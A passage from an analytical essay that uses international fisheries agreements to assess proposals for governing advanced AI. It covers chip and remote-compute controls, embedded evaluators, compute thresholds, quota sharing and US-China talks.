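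A high price attracts poachers but also pays for controls, as it did with toothfish. *Management effectiveness of large pelagic fisheries in the high seas* compares the research, rules and enforcement of the five main tuna RFMOs and measures how economic factors influence them. Including economic factors seems right, because a valuable fishery can afford better management. A study that compares management with stock condition but leaves out price may credit the rules with results that the money made possible.

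Powerful buyers better explain several of the successes, notably toothfish and bluefin. They had less effect on mackerel, partly because the EU is both the main market and a rival for the fish, so other states can dismiss its trade measures as an attempt to gain quota. A buyer also needs a way to refuse only the offender's fish, which the toothfish document provided and the mackerel eco-label did not.

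The statistics on power are mixed. In the Oslo-Seattle data, behaviour improved more where "pushers", the states that wanted stricter action, had the advantage in power. In the second database, the correlation between that advantage and the regime's contribution to compliance was 0.53 where interests clashed most and −0.14 where they largely aligned. But in the high-conflict cases, the correlation with progress on the problem was only 0.09. Strong states can apparently get others to obey a rule more easily than they can solve the problem it addresses. The EU's sanctions on the Faroes fit this pattern, since they lowered the herring quota but didn't produce a lasting settlement over mackerel.

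### Did the design of the agreement matter?

Young argues that an agreement's design often matters more than whether its problem is malign. He contrasts the poor management of Atlantic tuna by generally friendly states with the Antarctic regime that rivals created during the Cold War. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 mainly set aside territorial claims and kept out weapons, and its parties weren't dividing a catch. When they had to manage krill, they struggled too.

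Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that the nature of a problem influences both the agreement states design and the result they get, which makes it hard to isolate the agreement's effect. States facing an easy problem may readily accept strict rules and then do well, and an observer will credit the rules. Conversely, governments may reserve their toughest measures for the stocks in the worst condition, which makes those measures look useless.

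Timing is another source of bias, because governments usually act after a crisis. Suppose a stock produces 100 million young fish in an average year, with large random swings, and ministers tighten the rules only after a year with 60 million. On average, the next year will still produce 100 million, a rise of two-thirds, even if the new rules do nothing. Luck with spawning also helped eastern bluefin, and some toothfish poachers seem to have left because the stock was depleted rather than because of enforcement.

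The best evidence that an agreement's design matters comes from fisheries where the rules changed while the states, the fish and most other things stayed the same. Canada's halibut fleet shrank only once owners could lease out their quota, and krill boats crowded together once the rule that spread them out had lapsed. Behaviour changed quickly in both cases. These examples are strong evidence of how rules affect what boats do, but much weaker evidence of how they affect stocks, which take years to respond and also depend on the weather.

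Design therefore seems to matter most for conduct that someone can observe and attribute to a particular owner. Biology and fleet size have more effect on how fast a stock recovers, and bargaining power has more effect on who gets the fish. None of these explanations helps much in predicting when an agreement will break down. Breitmeier and colleagues used a version of the Oslo-Seattle model to predict changes within regimes over time. It predicted improvements fairly well, but none of the declines it predicted occurred, and it failed to predict any of the actual declines.

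## What fisheries suggest for agreements on AI

A fish that one state catches is lost to all the others. Only some of the gains from artificial intelligence (AI) come at other states' expense in this way, so fisheries are a guide to only part of the problem of reaching agreements on AI.

### Which gains are rivalrous

A lead over competitors is rivalrous because two developers can't both be ahead. A military advantage is rivalrous too. Donald Trump told reporters in November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. Market share is also rivalrous, although a growing market can give every seller more revenue, much as a recovering stock can raise every fleet's catch. Advanced chips and the electricity to run them are rivalrous as long as they are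 scarce.

Unlike fish, knowledge is not used up when people share it. A method for testing a model still works for its inventor after others learn it, though the inventor may lose a lead by sharing it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on collective ownership, discusses data, trained models and computing power as resources that a community could pool. Safety can also benefit many companies at once. If one company keeps its systems from attacking hospitals, its rivals benefit too, and nobody has less safety as a result.

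AI is therefore a benign problem where states want to avoid the same accident, and a malign one where they compete for the lead. The two are hard to separate, because a developer racing for the lead has less time for testing. Fishing fleets deplete the fish they compete for, whereas AI developers compete for a lead and may make everyone less safe in the process, including people in countries that develop no AI.

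### Lobster harbours and shipping rules

Some writers on AI already borrow ideas from fisheries and shipping. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) cites the lobster fishers of Maine, who defend informal territories around each harbour. They first give an intruder a verbal warning. If he persists, they interfere with his traps, then destroy his gear and finally exclude him. The paper treats this as support for building AI institutions on the principles of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. The example is weak support for an agreement between states, because lobsters stay in one place, and the fishers know one another and can see whose traps are in the water.

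The shipping model is closer. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, in four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards together with national regulators.
2. Each state writes them into law and licenses AI companies, large data centres and the training of the most capable models. Training is the computation that produces a model.
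3. The organisation checks whether the state really enforces its law, and certifies it if so.
4. Certified states refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

The International Maritime Organization works similarly. It audits states but can't punish them. If a state falls short, though, other countries may detain its ships or turn them away from port.

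If a comparison below between a fishery and AI has no named source, it is an inference from the ten cases that no AI agreement has yet tested.

### Ports and chips

Port controls worked against toothfish poachers because every ship has to land its catch. AI developers similarly have to get chips. Trager and colleagues name algorithms, data and computing power as three essential inputs to AI, and think computing power may be the easiest to control internationally. A state that supplies chips can refuse a sale without proving a crime or asking the buyer's government for permission, just as a port state can refuse a landing.

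The report also suggests making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Likewise, a country whose ports sheltered blacklisted ships would find other ports closed to its own fleet. Governments normally need political will to punish a cheat, but these rules would make punishment the easier choice. The report acknowledges that the whole arrangement could collapse if one or two large markets left.

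Chip controls face a problem that toothfish controls did not, because a country cut off from chips can learn to make them, while a poacher couldn't create a new Japanese market for his fish. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as they try to build their own supply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also reports his view that they are probably many years behind. If he is right, chip controls are effective now but will gradually become less so.

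The United States is also a competitor. Bessent says he aims to stay ahead, so China has as much reason to distrust American chip controls as Norway has to distrust an EU import ban on mackerel. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China can also put pressure on the United States through minerals such as gallium and germanium. Chip controls would be more like port controls if they applied to anyone who broke a joint limit, including American companies.

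### Flags and foreign data centres

Just as a shipowner can escape a rule by changing flags, a developer can escape one by renting chips in another country, without moving its staff or headquarters. Chinese companies have increasingly rented computing power in Southeast Asia since the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented this way could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

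On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts access to AI chips based on who owns the company using them, not where the chips are. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies from China, Russia and some 20 other places more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and data centres must check who owns their customers.

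Campaigners want something similar for Indian Ocean tuna, where a Spanish-owned boat under the Seychelles flag still counts as Seychellois. The chip rule also allows import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, similar to the EU's warnings to careless flag states.

But owners can adapt to an ownership test. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a developer could stay under it by renting 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres, although chips so far apart are harder to use for one large training run. Enforcement also depends on the government that holds the power, and even a strong state can be as slow to act as a lax ship registry. Four US agencies favoured blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so, according to The Business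 Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

Trager and colleagues' plan shares the weakness of flag-state enforcement in fisheries, because each government would oversee its own developers. The turbot dispute showed how little happens when only the offender's home state can punish. Trager and colleagues accept this risk because foreign inspectors in the leading laboratories might learn how to copy what they see.

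### Observers and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who heads the rival company OpenAI, endorsed the idea, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

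Embedded evaluators resemble the observers who helped reduce dolphin deaths in the eastern Pacific. To be as effective, evaluators would need to follow every large training run, depend on someone other than the developer for their next contract, and be able to trigger a pause. A company's own promise is the weakest way to secure the last two conditions, because a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave.

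The American government has a broader arrangement, also voluntary. In late September, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to these steps:

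| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

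Each company hires its own auditor, which is a little like letting a fishing captain choose the observer on his boat. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. In early December every deadline was still ahead, so nobody could yet judge whether the companies would comply.

A harder problem is that evaluators may miss a dangerous ability in a model because nobody thought to test for it, whereas fisheries observers can easily count dead dolphins. Trager and colleagues warn that the abilities of advanced models can be unpredictable. Some tests also require access to a model's internal workings. An evaluator with that much access could learn methods that a rival government would pay a lot for, while a fisheries observer learns only where one boat finds tuna. States are thought to have used the International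 Atomic Energy Agency to discover technical secrets, so the United States and China are unlikely to admit each other's evaluators soon.

### Fleet limits and computing power

A limit on computing power would avoid some of that problem, because a regulator can check how many chips a company used without learning its methods. Trager and colleagues, for example, suggest licensing any model whose training takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any data centre with more than 1,000 suitable chips.

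Both limits encourage the behaviour Pacific officials saw when companies built tuna boats just short of 80 metres. A developer can stop slightly below the threshold or divide a training run among several data centres. Data centres would therefore have to report what their customers were training.

Effort creep is a much bigger difficulty for computing power than for fishing days. Developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with less computation. Estimates of the pace vary, but suppose that each year's algorithms need a third of the computing power that the previous year's did. After two years, the same number of chips does the work of

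3 × 3 = 9

times as many. The table compares this with the 3% a year assumed for fishing boats.

| | Fishing days | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| What a fixed cap permits after two years, compared with the start | 1.06 times as much | 9 times as much |
| Cap that would cancel out two years of improvement | 94% of the original | 11% of the original |
| Time until a fixed cap permits nine times as much | about 74 years | 2 years |

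If the computing power needed for the same result halved each year instead of falling to a third, the cap would still permit four times as much effective computing power after two years. Finding better algorithms may itself take a lot of computing power. If so, a tight cap would slow the improvement, and it would weaken more slowly than these figures imply.

Trager and colleagues recognise that regulators would have to lower their threshold as training becomes more efficient. At the pace assumed here, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. States could agree on a formula for this in advance, as the bluefin commissions did for catch limits. But neither bluefin formula has yet had to impose a large cut, while this one would cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Each cut would also bring smaller developers under the rules, and they would object.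 A cap on computing power might still allow an extra year or two for safety work. A tuna commission would consider that a poor result, but it could matter a great deal in AI.

The other lesson from fishing fleets is to set limits before people build the boats. It is already late for that in AI. Trump said in November that he was open to "reasonable" rules but not to any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. Trawler owners who are still paying off their boats say much the same about quota cuts. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, but every new data centre adds to the number of investors and workers who would lose from such measures.

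### Shares for late-coming developers

Governments that capped computing power would have to divide it. If they divided it by past use, American companies would receive most of it, for the same reason that quotas based on past catches favor long-established fleets. A freeze at current levels would draw the same objection from latecomers that India makes to the fishing subsidy rules.

Trager and colleagues expect less advanced states to resist being shut out. They suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for whichever states have the most advanced AI at the time, while still giving other states a say, and sharing safe AI technology and its benefits widely. Such sharing would work like a side payment in a fisheries agreement. It is easier with AI, because a state that agrees not to train its own advanced models can be given the use of an existing one for the modest cost of running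 it, while a state that stops fishing can receive fish only if someone else gives them up. The state without its own models would still need assurance that the supplier couldn't cut off access during a quarrel.

The value of a fishing quota also rises roughly in line with its size, but the value of a share of computing power may not. If two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion and revenue follows each one's share of computing power, a developer that secretly raises its share from 49% to 51% gains $2 billion. If the leader instead takes the whole market, the same breach gains $100 billion. The first case resembles a fishery, and an agreement on shares has a fair chance. In the second, each side would fear even tiny violations, so no division would feel safe. Several companies have so far sold advanced models at the same time, which suggests the market is closer to the first case,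 but governments that think about military advantage may well assume the second.

### Consensus between two great powers

The United States and China have begun to talk, mainly about the benign part of the problem. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session would be on 27 November. Bessent expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

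Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. Fisheries commissions likewise depend on national catch reports, which were badly wrong for both bluefin species.

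Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. The leaders parted without settling the chip dispute and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

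The mackerel states can similarly agree on a total catch based on scientific advice, but not on who should accept a smaller share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

A wider agreement would raise the question of who can block it. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Trager and colleagues doubt that a UN body is the obvious choice, because the Security Council's permanent members want different things from AI regulation, and suggest that a smaller group of states could go first.

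The lapse of the rule that spread out krill fishing suggests that negotiators of an AI agreement should consider what happens when talks fail. A limit that stays in force until members replace it would be safer than one that needs renewal every few years. But governments are least willing to accept a permanent rule when the technology is changing fast. No voting rule can keep a great power from leaving, so an agreement would last only while the United States and China each preferred it to an open race.

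### Recovery, repetition and missing surveys

Eastern bluefin recovered after a year in which boats caught twice the legal limit. There is no comparable recovery after a developer publishes a dangerous model, because people can copy it within hours and no authority can collect the copies. Trager and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than creating it, so many more people could use a leaked or published model than could have built one. Fisheries commissions mostly punish violations after the fact, by cutting next year's quota or refusing the next landing. An AI agreement would have to rely much more on checks before release.

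A single breach may also matter more, which weakens the threat that holds fishing agreements together. In the game with two identical states, restraint earns each of them 0.125 a round. If next round's profit counts for 90% of this round's, lasting restraint is worth 1.25 in total. A state that cheats earns 0.139 at once, and its later profits are worth 1.00 because the other state punishes it forever. Now add a chance p that the breach puts the cheat so far ahead that it has the whole fishery to itself from the next round on. Its later profits would then be worth 2.25, and cheating pays if

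0.139 + (1 − p) × 1.00 + p × 2.25 > 1.25

This holds whenever p is above about 9%. A fishing fleet has almost no chance of gaining lasting control of a fishery through one good season. Nobody knows the chance that a burst of secret AI development would produce a lasting lead, but governments that put it at one in ten would find restraint hard to sustain.

AI has no equivalent of a yearly stock survey. Estimates of mackerel are rough, and ICES has had to correct them, but they give ministers a figure in tonnes and a danger level to compare it with. Tests of AI models measure what the models can do, but there is no agreed way to work out from the results how close a disaster is. Without such a measure, a formula like the one used for bluefin would have no reliable input. Incident reports and records of computing power could fill part of the gap, though both describe developers' activity better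 than the danger it creates.

The most hopeful difference from fisheries is that AI has few leading developers. Six companies signed the American accord, and two states have most of the capacity to build advanced models. In the fishing models, two players keep far more of the gain from cooperation than ten do, and can more easily tell who cheated. This advantage may not last, because better algorithms are reducing the computing power needed to train a model. If they keep cutting it by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $900 million today would cost $100 million in two years at the same chip prices, and many more companies and governments could afford one.
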